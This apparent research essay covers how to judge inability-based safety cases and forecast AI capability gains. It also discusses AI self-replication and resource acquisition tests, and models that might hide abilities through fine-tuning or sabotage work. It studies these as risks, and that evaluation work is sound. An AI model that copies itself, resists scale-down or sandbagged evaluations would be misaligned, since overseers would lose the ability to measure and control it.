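Outside obstacles can also weaken, including the need for expensive hardware, which once looked like a firm limit on where a copy could run. Anthropic ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, or roughly $825 in total. The hardware requirement is therefore lower than the size of the leading models would suggest. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said, fairly, that getting a model to work on cheap televisions was not a major threat in itself. Anthropic expects such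 systems to replicate slowly, and dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Warns Smaller AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that its experiments did not show replication through commercial data centres.

Anyone who claims that models will remain unable to replicate autonomously therefore has to specify which defences they assume, as well as the amount of training and the period. If a model fails because a cloud company rejects its payment, the failure is evidence about that company's controls at the time. An evaluator who counts it together with coding errors will understate both the model's ability and the importance of the controls.

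### How developers classify the risk

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, originally listed autonomous replication as a trigger for a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that version 2.0, in 2024, made replication a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require ASL-3, and that version 3.0, in 2026, dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds.

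According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI moved in the same direction by reclassifying replication as a research topic, so a model that demonstrated it could still be released. This account is second-hand and less reliable than the history of Anthropic's policy. Some other organisations still give the risk its own category. In February 2026 *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* added a test in which an automated process keeps scaling down an agent's services, to see whether the agent copies itself in response.

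These changes don't show that either company lowered the priority because models had scored badly. Low scores could have been a reason in 2024, but they would be a strange one in 2026, a few months after AISI reported success rates above 60%. A developer might instead think that replication is dangerous mainly in combination with skills it already tracks, such as hacking, or that other risks are more urgent. METR suggested in 2024 that AI systems doing AI research autonomously might be an even greater concern.

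The reason for a decision affects when a developer should reconsider it. If the decision was based on low scores, the developer should revisit it as the scores rise, and they have risen a great deal since 2023. If a developer relies on its cyber thresholds to cover replication, it should check whether a model could copy itself between poorly defended machines while staying below those thresholds. Palisade's results with small open models suggest that it could.

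## Judging a safety argument that rests on inability

A developer that wants to release a model may make an inability argument, which is a safety case, or part of one, claiming that the model is too weak to cause a particular serious harm. Low scores are the main evidence for this claim, so a reviewer has to decide whether the developer has done enough to show that the scores would stay low.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares the possible safety arguments to reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be a baby who can't walk (inability), in jail (control) or honest (trustworthiness), or a reliable security chief may say the diamond is safe (deference). An inability argument has to hold even if anybody could download the model and remove every restriction. Developers can make such an argument without new research, but Clymer and colleagues expected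 it to stop working as models improved. A system that could automate half of all intellectual work could probably also earn money and copy itself on the internet.

### The six premises

Clymer and colleagues break the argument into six premises, and the conclusion needs all of them:

1. Strategies: a red team, whose members play the part of attackers, has identified the ways in which users or the model itself could cause the harm.
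2. Proxy tasks: the team has chosen safe test tasks such that a model that fails them could not carry out those strategies.
3. Failure after training: the model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
4. Reliable fine-tuning: fine-tuning brings out whatever ability the model has on these tasks.
5. Persistence: the model will keep failing throughout the deployment window (the period for which the developer wants to run it), even if it learns or people modify it.
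6. A competitive red team: the team is about as good as real users, and the model, at finding harmful strategies.

One of their examples is an AI system that builds up money and power by surviving on the internet. The proxy task is to use a web browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Failing this test is meant to be strong evidence that a system can't cause the harm, although plenty of harmless systems could pass it. That inference holds only if every route to the harm requires the same skills, and a system that could get money some other way wouldn't need the account.

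Clymer and colleagues prefer fine-tuning on human demonstrations to RL for the training step, because they regard a failed RL run as weaker evidence of inability. Fine-tuning on demonstrations can also fail, because the model might be able to do the task by a different method from the demonstrators', the training might go wrong technically, or there might be too few examples. A sufficiently advanced model might also resist the training. Clymer and colleagues admit that researchers do not understand well when the training step works.

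They also expect every red team to miss something, especially the best scaffold for a task. So the developer has to argue that better scaffolds would not add enough capability to matter, or promise to watch for them and test again.

Developers can test part of the claim that their red team is competitive. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of finding, with an internal method, everything that the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty could find. The bounty paid outsiders for discovering ways around the filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September 2026, and declared the goal complete in October. This comparison concerned safeguards, and bounty hunters may be weaker than a government's team. But a developer could test elicitation the same way, by paying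 outsiders to raise a model's score in a neglected domain and checking whether they beat its own staff.

### What breaks when nobody has targeted the domain

A developer that offers only benchmark scores from a domain at grade 0 on the earlier checklist has no evidence that the model would fail after training, because nobody has trained it in that domain. If the developer then runs the training and the model still fails, it is hard to tell whether the training was any good, because nobody has collected demonstrations for the domain before and no earlier success shows that the method works there.

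The claim of persistence suffers most. In coding, one more month of work by one more team will probably add little, because many teams have already taken the easy gains. In an untargeted domain the easy gains are still available to the first outsider who writes a decent scaffold or collects a few hundred examples. (The argument is about one model, so a better model next year doesn't refute it. But it does have to cover whatever people can add to this one.)

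Proxy tasks are also less reliable in a domain no developer has trained for. A model may fail a test because the format is unfamiliar, as older models did on multiple-choice questions, and such a failure is no evidence of whether it could carry out the harmful strategy.

Identifying the strategies depends much less on what developers have trained for, because a red team that includes people who know the field can do this well even if no developer has ever worked on that field.

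### A template, a sketch and a checklist

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out the argument in detail for cyber attacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. The developer describes specific threats, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a person with some technical skill but no security expertise attacks critical infrastructure, and the developer claims that the model would not raise that person to the level of a security apprentice. The developer uses competition challenges as proxy tasks for the easiest threats, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. To set the pass mark, evaluators measure how well people at each skill level do with only an internet search.

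How much elicitation is needed depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues think limited effort may be enough for unsophisticated attackers. For sophisticated ones, they want evaluators to use the best known tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning. Evaluators would continue until they see no more failures with a simple general fix, which METR calls spurious failures, and further work brings little improvement. The developer should also follow public leaderboards to see what others achieve with similar models, and let independent reviewers read the records of individual runs.

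Matching elicitation effort to the attacker's skill makes sense, but it can underestimate what unskilled attackers can do. Someone who couldn't write a good scaffold can download one once a more skilled person publishes it. In an untargeted domain, nobody may have published one yet, so elicitation that matches an unskilled attacker's abilities today may be far too weak in six months.

Goemans and colleagues list "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence offered for it. Three of them concern elicitation:

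- Some people keep their improvements secret, so evaluators can't copy them.
- An attacker may have better training data, such as a government's private collection of software vulnerabilities.
- A model might hide its ability and keep hiding it through fine-tuning.

For secret improvements and better data, they recommend a more cautious danger threshold, which amounts to a safety margin.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) includes such a margin in its sketch of an inability argument. The margin covers a year of expected gains from scaffolds and prompts, plus further training with more than 10% of the compute used in the first stage of training. Once improvements exceed that margin, the developer has to write a new safety case. The training allowance is generous, since fine-tuning in the examples collected by Davidson and colleagues typically took less than 1%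 of the original compute. But the sketch gives no method for estimating a year of gains.

The sketch is also meant to show that the chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million a year. Buhl and colleagues offer it only as an illustration, and low scores in an unprepared domain could not support a number that small. Goemans and colleagues stated their threshold in words because they thought nobody could yet evaluate a numerical one reliably, which seems more honest for now.

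Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, turned the possible defeaters into a checklist of 19 questions for a cyber inability argument. Several concern elicitation. Have similar test methods failed to bring out a model's full ability in the past? Did the evaluators pick an unusually hard proxy task that the model was likely to fail anyway? Did they assume the inability that the test was meant to show? That last mistake is easy to make in an untargeted domain, where an evaluator who expects the model to fail may spend only two days on prompts and then treat the low score as evidence of inability.

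They also had language models estimate how likely each of Goemans and colleagues' defeaters was to hold. The estimates were 73% for attackers having better data, 62% for evaluators not seeing others' improvements, and 19% for models scheming their way past fine-tuning. Ten repeated runs gave similar figures, which shows only that the method is consistent. The order is plausible, since insufficient effort is a much more ordinary problem than deliberate deception by a model.

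Their arithmetic is more useful. They took a small piece of the argument with seven parts, all of which had to be true, and asked how sure a reviewer must be of each part to be 95% sure of the whole. If the doubts are independent:

required confidence in each part = 0.95^(1/7) = 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach this level for claims about the future. By the same method, a reviewer who is 90% sure of each of the six premises above would be only 53% sure of the conclusion (0.9⁶). Real doubts overlap, so neither figure is exact, and a developer can increase confidence in a claim by finding several independent arguments for it. Still, good evidence for five premises does not make the argument nearly complete if there is none for persistence.

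Developers write these arguments about their own products, so they have a reason to stop looking for flaws once the case seems good enough. Barrett and colleagues recommend that other people, inside and outside the company, try to refute it. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to read the safety case alongside a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous. In a domain no developer has trained for, the obvious task for those experts is to try to raise the system's score.

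### What the frameworks require

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, specified 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold buffer in scale between a tested model and the danger threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these figures with more general requirements to match the efforts of likely adversaries and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results.

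Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) also lists where its tests had fallen short of the old rules. Some tests omitted basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because it had no method that could predict it with confidence. Anthropic considered the risk from these gaps low. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, so that its staff would not have to rush elicitation.

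Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, doesn't prescribe an elicitation method or a numerical margin. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with its evidence and reasoning about all its publicly deployed models. It also promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Regular reports mean that Anthropic has to revisit old conclusions, but the policy doesn't require it to rerun the tests behind them.

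The policy is more specific about attackers. For known types of chemical and biological weapons, the concern is people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new types, it is a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. An inability argument can rule out the second danger only if testers have trained the model and elicited its capabilities as such a team would, which takes far more than a few days of work on prompts.

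Less now depends on whether an inability argument holds, because it has become one part of a wider judgement about risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy included a pledge to pause if Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place in time. Under the current version, Anthropic commits to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead over its competitors.

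The other main frameworks also describe elicitation mostly by its purpose. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, evaluators use the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses, and they add fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI treats the resulting score as a lower bound. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relied on early-warning tests with an alert threshold low enough that a model scoring below it in one round of testing should not reach the dangerous level before the next.

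The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most explicit of these frameworks about the problem. Companies that sign it agree to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model, keep a safety margin for under-elicitation and later improvements, and update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. None of the frameworks specifies how large the margin should be, so a reviewer has to ask how the developer chose its size.

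### Setting a margin

A safety margin is the distance kept between a measured capability and a danger threshold to allow for improvements not yet tried. If the capability has a scale on which ratios make sense, such as the length of task a model can complete, the calculation is simple in principle:

highest acceptable measurement = danger level ÷ (gain from better elicitation × gain from outside training × allowance for measurement error)

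Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 16-hour tasks. Better elicitation might triple its task length, outside training might double it, and the true length might be 30% above the measured one. These allowances multiply to about 7.8, so the model is acceptable only if its measured task length is at most about 2 hours. The figures are invented, but gains of this size do occur. A larger token budget alone raised AISI's estimate for the best models' cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14, a sevenfold increase that would have taken up nearly all of that 7.8-fold margin.

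A score of 0% is a poor basis for estimating a safety margin, because the model could be one step from success or a hundred. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task and on its separate components. The margin is then the difference in difficulty between the hardest version the model can do and the full task.

In a domain developers have already trained for, evaluators can look up how much scaffolds and training have raised scores. In an untargeted domain, they have to use figures from the most similar domain and allow a wider margin of error. They can also do some of the training themselves and measure part of the gain instead of guessing it. A developer that has made a serious effort to raise the score can therefore justify a smaller margin than one that hasn't tried.

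### Expiry dates and triggers

A margin covers a certain amount of improvement, so it runs out once that much improvement has happened. If outside work doubles what a given model can do every d months, a margin of factor M lasts for:

time until the margin runs out = d × log₂ M

A fourfold margin lasts a year if the doubling time is six months, and only six months if it is three. The relevant rate is the improvement people can get out of one fixed model, which evaluators have measured much less often than the progress from each model to the next. Because the rate is so uncertain, an argument also needs triggers that would end it early. In an untargeted domain, good ones would be:

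- somebody releases training data, an RL environment or a specialised scaffold for the domain
- a comparable model's score rises sharply
- the developer gives users fine-tuning access, new tools or much larger token budgets
- somebody steals the weights
- a real incident involves a skill the model supposedly lacks.

A trigger is useful only if somebody is watching for it and has the authority to act. Goemans and colleagues ask for a monitoring system and written procedures for revising the safety case and for taking the model offline quickly. They also warn that harm might come faster than the response, and that a company has strong financial reasons not to withdraw a product. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a developer claiming that it could detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. A reviewer could check such a claim with a drill.

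All this works only for a hosted model, which users reach through the developer's servers, because a developer can't recall released weights. An expiry date on the argument for released weights would mark the day after which nobody knows whether the model is still safe, but nobody could act on it.

The margin for released weights therefore has to cover anything people might do with the model for as long as it is used, including training it on data that doesn't exist yet. This is why OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous before release was the right kind of test, whatever its limits. For a hosted model, a developer can accept a smaller margin if the safety argument expires soon and the weights are secure.

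### How a null result ages

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices do biology in a laboratory. Some of the 153 participants worked with language models from mid-2025, and the others had the internet without them. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the full set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without.

This is much closer to the real question than a quiz is, and Goemans and colleagues had complained about the shortage of reliable evidence of this kind. But the trial was too small to rule out a large benefit from the models. Only 4 of 77 people succeeded with the models and 5 of 76 without them, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 points worse with the models to 6 points better. The models could therefore have nearly doubled the novices' success rate without the trial detecting it. A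 trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6%. With about 76 in each, the chance was under 30%.

The trial gives firmer evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable most novices to complete this work, at least in the time and conditions tested. With 4 successes in 77, the true success rate for novices with AI help was probably below about 13%. Yet OpenAI's o3, from the same year, had beaten the expert baseline on three of the company's four biology tests. High scores on these written proxy tasks evidently did not mean that most novices could do the lab work with AI help.

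The result is weaker evidence about newer models, which may explain procedures better, notice more mistakes in a photograph or a description, and need less skill from the user. By October 2026 the models in the trial were more than a year old. A developer could still cite the trial for a model that is no better at biology than those tested, if the developer can show this with equally good elicitation. For a stronger model, the trial provides a design to repeat and a baseline for novices with only the internet, but no reason to think that the model is safe.

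### A worked case

In this fictional example, a company called Marlow wants to release a model called Heron. Marlow claims that a person with no railway knowledge could not disrupt a main line's signals by handing the whole job to Heron. Its evidence is that Heron scored 4% on 200 tasks in a simulated signalling system. Apprentice technicians average 50% on these tasks, and Marlow treats that score as the danger level. A reviewer examines the argument's premises, and Marlow does the extra work she asks for.

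| Premise | What Marlow first offered | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies | Two former signalling engineers listed five ways to disrupt the signals | The tasks cover four, but not deceiving staff by telephone |
| Proxy tasks | 200 simulated tasks | Suitable for the four, since each needs the skills tested |
| Failure after training | 4% after two days of prompt work, with no training | Heron could not open the diagram files. With converted files and a larger token budget, it scores 19% |
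| Reliable fine-tuning | Nothing | After two months of training on 800 worked solutions, it scores 37%, and the score was still rising when the solutions ran out |
| Persistence | A statement that Marlow expects no change | No margin, end date or triggers |
| Competitive red team | Marlow's own staff | An outside team with railway experience also reached 19% without training |

The original 4% was mostly a measurement of whether Heron could open a file. The reviewer now considers two kinds of release separately.

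If Marlow hosts Heron and does not let users fine-tune it, the relevant score is 19%. Allowing for chance, the true figure could be about 24%. On similar industrial tasks, better scaffolds have added about 6 points in six months. No such record exists for signalling, so the reviewer doubles this to 12 points. The total would be 36% after six months, which is comfortably below 50%, and 48% after a year, which is too close.

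If Marlow releases the weights, outsiders can train the model, so the relevant score is 37%, or about 44% allowing for chance. Adding the same 12 points gives 56% within six months, even without more training data. Marlow also couldn't withdraw the model afterwards.

The reviewer accepts the argument for six months, but only for a hosted release without fine-tuning access and only for the four strategies the tasks cover. Marlow has to test telephone deception separately before the release, and repeat the signalling test early if anyone publishes a scaffold or training data for railway systems. The reviewer rejects the argument for releasing the weights. Others can see that she doubled the scaffold allowance, and might dispute that choice.

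### The case against large margins

A developer could fairly object that a reviewer can always ask for more. A reviewer who allows a factor of three each for better scaffolds, training and better data, and a factor of two for measurement error, would require a 54-fold margin, which hardly any useful model would meet. The number of untargeted domains is also practically unlimited. If a low score counted only after somebody had spent months trying to raise it, no developer could finish testing, and every release would look unsafe.

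Such delays can cause harm. Heron might help engineers find dangerous faults in old signalling systems, and those faults remain while Marlow collects another thousand worked solutions. Anthropic similarly argues in its current policy that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Large margins can also look more scientific than they are. Anthropic gave up its sixfold buffer partly because nobody could say with confidence how large the buffer should be.

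For these reasons, margins should be proportionate, but they are still necessary. Multiplying the worst case for every factor exaggerates the danger when the factors are unlikely to reach their worst values together, so a reviewer should estimate the combined gain, and measure it where she can. A spreadsheet skill that nobody has trained for doesn't need a safety case. She can concentrate the most demanding work on domains where failure would be catastrophic, since Clymer and colleagues recommend setting a lower acceptable probability for worse harms.

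If a developer's inability argument is rejected, it can still argue for release on the grounds that its safeguards would stop the harm or that the model would not attempt it. Anthropic did something similar in February 2026. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work.

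## Forecasting a domain that lags

A safety argument covers one model for a limited time. A forecaster asks about models that don't exist yet, and usually starts from a chart of past scores. Suppose the best model scored 3%, 4% and 4% in three successive years on the invented test of railway signalling diagrams. A straight line through those points gives about 5% for the following year. That is a sensible forecast if developers go on ignoring the domain. But the chart contains no example of anyone trying, so it can't show what would happen if somebody did. (No chart of earlier scores would have predicted the effect of OpenAI's two settings on ARC-AGI-3.)

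A lagging domain can catch up in two ways. General progress may raise its scores through spillover, or a developer may decide to train for it. These need separate estimates because they have different causes. Spillover depends on how fast models improve overall and how many skills the domain shares with coding and other favoured subjects, while a developer's decision to train for the domain depends on whether someone with money wants the skill.

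### A simple model

A short formula combines the two routes:

P = 1 − exp(−(s + hq)T)

P is the probability that a leading model passes a stated score within T years. Spillover alone takes domains of this kind past that score at a yearly rate s. New targeted efforts begin at a yearly rate h, and each succeeds with probability q. The formula comes from a standard result: if successes arrive at random at a steady rate r, the chance of none in T years is exp(−rT).

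Take s = 0.15, h = 0.3 and q = 0.6. A new effort of some stated size, say a small team for six months, then begins about once every three years and works slightly more often than not. Over two years:

P = 1 − exp(−(0.15 + 0.3 × 0.6) × 2) = 1 − exp(−0.66) = 48%

A forecaster who ignores targeting gets 1 − exp(−0.30), or 26%. One who extends the flat line gets roughly zero.

These values are illustrative, and only s seems easy to measure. If 3 of 20 comparable domains with no known effort passed their thresholds in a year, s would be about 0.16. Developers rarely announce when they start an effort, so h is a guess. There is no track record for q because nobody has kept a list of lagging domains, efforts and results.

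The formula also assumes that efforts are independent, so a second team has the same 60% chance after the first team fails. At the opposite extreme, any competent effort would succeed in 60% of lagging domains, and no effort would succeed in the rest. This second assumption lowers the two-year forecast only from 48% to 46%, because a second effort is unlikely in that time. Over ten years, counting only the targeting route, it lowers the chance of success from 83% to 57%. A forecaster should therefore trust the formula less over long periods and lower q after each serious failure.

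Efforts also take time to affect a score. If each takes six months, only those that begin in the first 18 months count, and the two-year figure drops to 43%. And h is unlikely to stay constant, since one company's success probably draws in its rivals.

The rate of spillover can change too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of software task that AI can complete half the time, and finds that if growth in computing power halves, growth in task length also halves. In an illustrative slowdown, AI reaches month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The model assumes that AI won't greatly speed up its own development through better software alone, which the paper calls contestable. If it did, s could rise sharply.

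### Forecasts and results

Experts have often underestimated AI's progress on tests, sometimes by years. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters, most of whom expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on the test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had matched that team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

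No developer is publicly known to have trained a model for this test, and developers had little reason to want a high score because they ran it to check for danger. Virology was therefore at about grade 1 on the earlier checklist, and spillover is the most likely explanation for the rise. The experts seem to have set s far too low in the formula.

Developers were already targeting coding heavily when experts underestimated how quickly models would improve at it. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked another expert panel about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

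That forecast was wrong as worded, but the jump in ability may be smaller than it looks. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems. The four leading models had each solved one, and three different problems between them, before GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a 95% confidence interval around GPT-5.2's score of 33% runs from roughly 12% to 62%.

The two cases show that AI can progress faster than experts forecast, both in domains where developers have worked hard and in domains where they apparently haven't worked at all. Neither case shows a developer taking up a neglected domain and closing the gap.

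The same pattern appeared before these surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes forecasts that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) both put too little probability on the scores that models later achieved. Machine learning researchers did better by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

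In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the eventual outcomes of four AI questions an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts gave them 24.6%. One of the questions was about AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The same tournament also provides the best argument for a flat-line forecast. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual forecasters on 38 questions across many subjects failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. Many of those questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Scores on popular AI benchmarks have not fit either description, but scores in a neglected domain could move slowly for years.

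Benchmark forecasts for 2025, from a group that mostly expected fast progress, were fairly close overall. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 respondents, mostly early in their careers if they worked in AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, but that half forecast no better than the rest. None of the four benchmarks below was in an untargeted domain by the end of that year:

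| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

(OpenAI's o3 soon raised the starting scores to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified.)

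The SWE-bench Verified result is a reason not to expect too much from targeted effort. Some respondents forecast a high score because Anthropic often put the benchmark first in its announcements and because some developers had staff whose job was to raise the score. Epoch AI thinks these reasons were broadly right, but the score fell short of the median forecast. On Cybench, many respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny, but the result was 20 points above the forecast.

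Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the randomised trial of novices in a biology laboratory. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 27% of novices with language models would finish the core tasks, compared with 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Chance can't easily explain an error that large, even in a small trial.

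Superforecasters, who had been among the most pessimistic groups about benchmarks, came closest to the actual result here, with a median of 16%. Virologists gave 40%. Expecting little change works badly for forecasting written tests, but it worked well for forecasting what beginners could do at a laboratory bench. After learning the results, the respondents predicted that 7% of novices with models would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. That small increase makes little allowance for the possibility that a developer will build a good laboratory assistant in the meantime.

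### Levels and growth rates across domains

A domain can lag because its scores started low or because they rise slowly, and the two cases call for different forecasts. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) separates them by converting scores on nine existing benchmarks into the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. To do this, METR fitted a curve relating the chance of success to task length. For some benchmarks it had only an overall score and had to assume the curve was as steep as the one for its own software tasks, so individual results are rough.

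In software, scientific questions and maths contests, the best models could handle tasks of about 50 to 200 minutes, and that length was doubling every two to six months. In computer use, where a model operates websites and ordinary programs, the tasks models could handle were 40 to 100 times shorter but lengthening at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving system was improving much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months.

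The time a lagging domain needs to reach the leaders' present level is:

catch-up time = doubling time × log₂(size of the gap)

For a 50-fold gap, log₂ 50 is about 5.6. At one doubling every four months, the domain gets there in just under two years, which agrees with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. At one every 20 months it takes more than nine years. A forecaster who knows only that a domain is far behind can't tell these cases apart. (The leading domains keep moving too, so with equal growth rates the domain never closes the gap, and stays two years behind.)

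METR had few examples of domains with such short tasks, so it could not say whether they would catch up or stagnate. Scores on OSWorld have since settled part of this question. The best score was 72.6% at the end of 2025, about the same as the 72% that people managed in the benchmark's original study. Some effort had gone into raising scores, as some of the leaderboard entries that METR used combined a general model with a small extra one for locating things on the screen. But people take a median of about 112 seconds per task, according to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?*, so a high score doesn't show that a model could do an afternoon's office work.

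Newer measurements still show large differences in growth. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a Lyptus Research study that put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon on offensive cyber tasks at roughly three hours, with a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. AISI's cyber trend, which uses a stricter success rate, is slightly faster. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) gives the same model a 90% confidence interval of 1.77 to 9.25 hours on hard computational maths problems. The model's time horizons in the two domains may be similar, but the tests differ and the maths interval is wide.

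Models improve more slowly at answering questions without writing out their reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) finds doubling times of 246 to 387 days, depending on the kind of question, though several of the estimates rest on few benchmarks. Developers have put much of their recent training into written reasoning, so answering without it may be closer to an untargeted skill. If so, these figures roughly indicate how fast a skill improves through spillover alone, which is slower than progress in the best-funded domains but still substantial.

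All these comparisons probably over-represent domains where AI improves quickly. METR points out that researchers may choose to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, and that tests that are easy to run and score are also easy to improve on through RL. Its 2025 comparison contained almost nothing about the central skills of management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

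### What makes a targeted effort likely to succeed

People remember fast catch-ups better than failures, so a forecaster should start with a lower q than the famous cases suggest. Self-driving is a good corrective. It has had years of dedicated work, yet Tesla's system improved slowly by METR's measure. (METR used distances between interventions reported by drivers, and thinks Waymo was probably far ahead, so the result is about one company's system.)

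AI performance is harder to improve in some domains than in coding because attempts take longer or are harder to grade. A developer can run thousands of programming attempts in an hour and let a computer grade them, while the laboratory trial needed eight weeks and real cells to produce one comparison. Grading is also harder when quality depends on judgement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents' performance drops substantially when people assess the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. Training against the automatic check could then raise the score without making the work much better.

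A forecaster can look for these features before choosing a value for q:

| Feature | Raises q | Lowers q |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | A program can reliably check an attempt | Experts have to judge it and often disagree |
| Feedback | Results arrive in seconds or minutes | Results take weeks or need physical equipment |
| Data | Many worked solutions exist, or experts can write them cheaply | Few people have the skill, or the data is secret |
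| Present ability | The model occasionally completes the whole task | It never does, and also fails the separate steps |
| Causes of failure | Most failures come from one component | Failures come from many unrelated weaknesses |
| Earlier efforts | A similar domain improved after modest work | A serious effort failed and nobody has a new method |

OSWorld's early results clearly suggested that the benchmark was tractable. In a sample of 550 failures, more than three-quarters involved inaccurate mouse clicks, even though the models' plans were often sound. A developer could see that clicking needed work and that improving it would help with nearly every task. Failures that come from weak general skills, as most of gpt-oss's failures on cyber tasks did, lower q for a narrow training effort but raise s.

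Nobody has tested how much each feature should change q, but even a large change in q has a limited effect on a short forecast. With the other values as before, lowering q from 0.6 to 0.2 reduces the two-year probability from 48% to 34%, and raising q to 0.8 increases it to 54%. Evidence that a serious effort has already begun can change the forecast more.

### Signs that a developer has redirected effort

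Some signs appear before scores rise and others only afterwards. In rough order of when an outsider might see them, they are:

- The developer advertises jobs for specialists in the field, or data companies recruit such people to write and grade practice tasks.
- Vendors start selling training environments for the domain.
- The developer releases a tool or trial product that depends on the skill.
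- One company's score rises well above the level its general capability predicts, while its rivals stay where they were.
- The benchmark appears in launch tables, then moves towards the top.
- The developer announces that it trained for the domain.

The last three signs usually appear with the higher score or after it, so they are more useful for forecasting what rivals will do next. The early signs give more warning but also more false alarms, because a company may hire two specialists to test for danger, or a vendor may build an environment that nobody buys.

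Suppose the evidence is good enough to be sure that one serious effort will finish within two years. Using the original values and assuming no further efforts:

P = 1 − exp(−0.15 × 2) × (1 − 0.6) = 70%

A rumour with a 50% chance of being true should barely change the forecast, because the original values already imply a 45% chance that at least one effort will begin within two years.

Seeing no signs of work on a domain is only mild evidence that nobody is working on it, because developers can train models privately. A forecaster with some money can learn more by making a small effort to raise the score and measuring the result. AISI considers elicitation experiments a promising, cheap proxy for the capabilities of future models, though it presents this as an area of continuing interest, not an established method. If a week of better prompts and tools raises the score sharply, the forecaster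 has reason to raise both s and q. If the score barely moves, the forecaster should lower them a little, and by more if a training run also fails.
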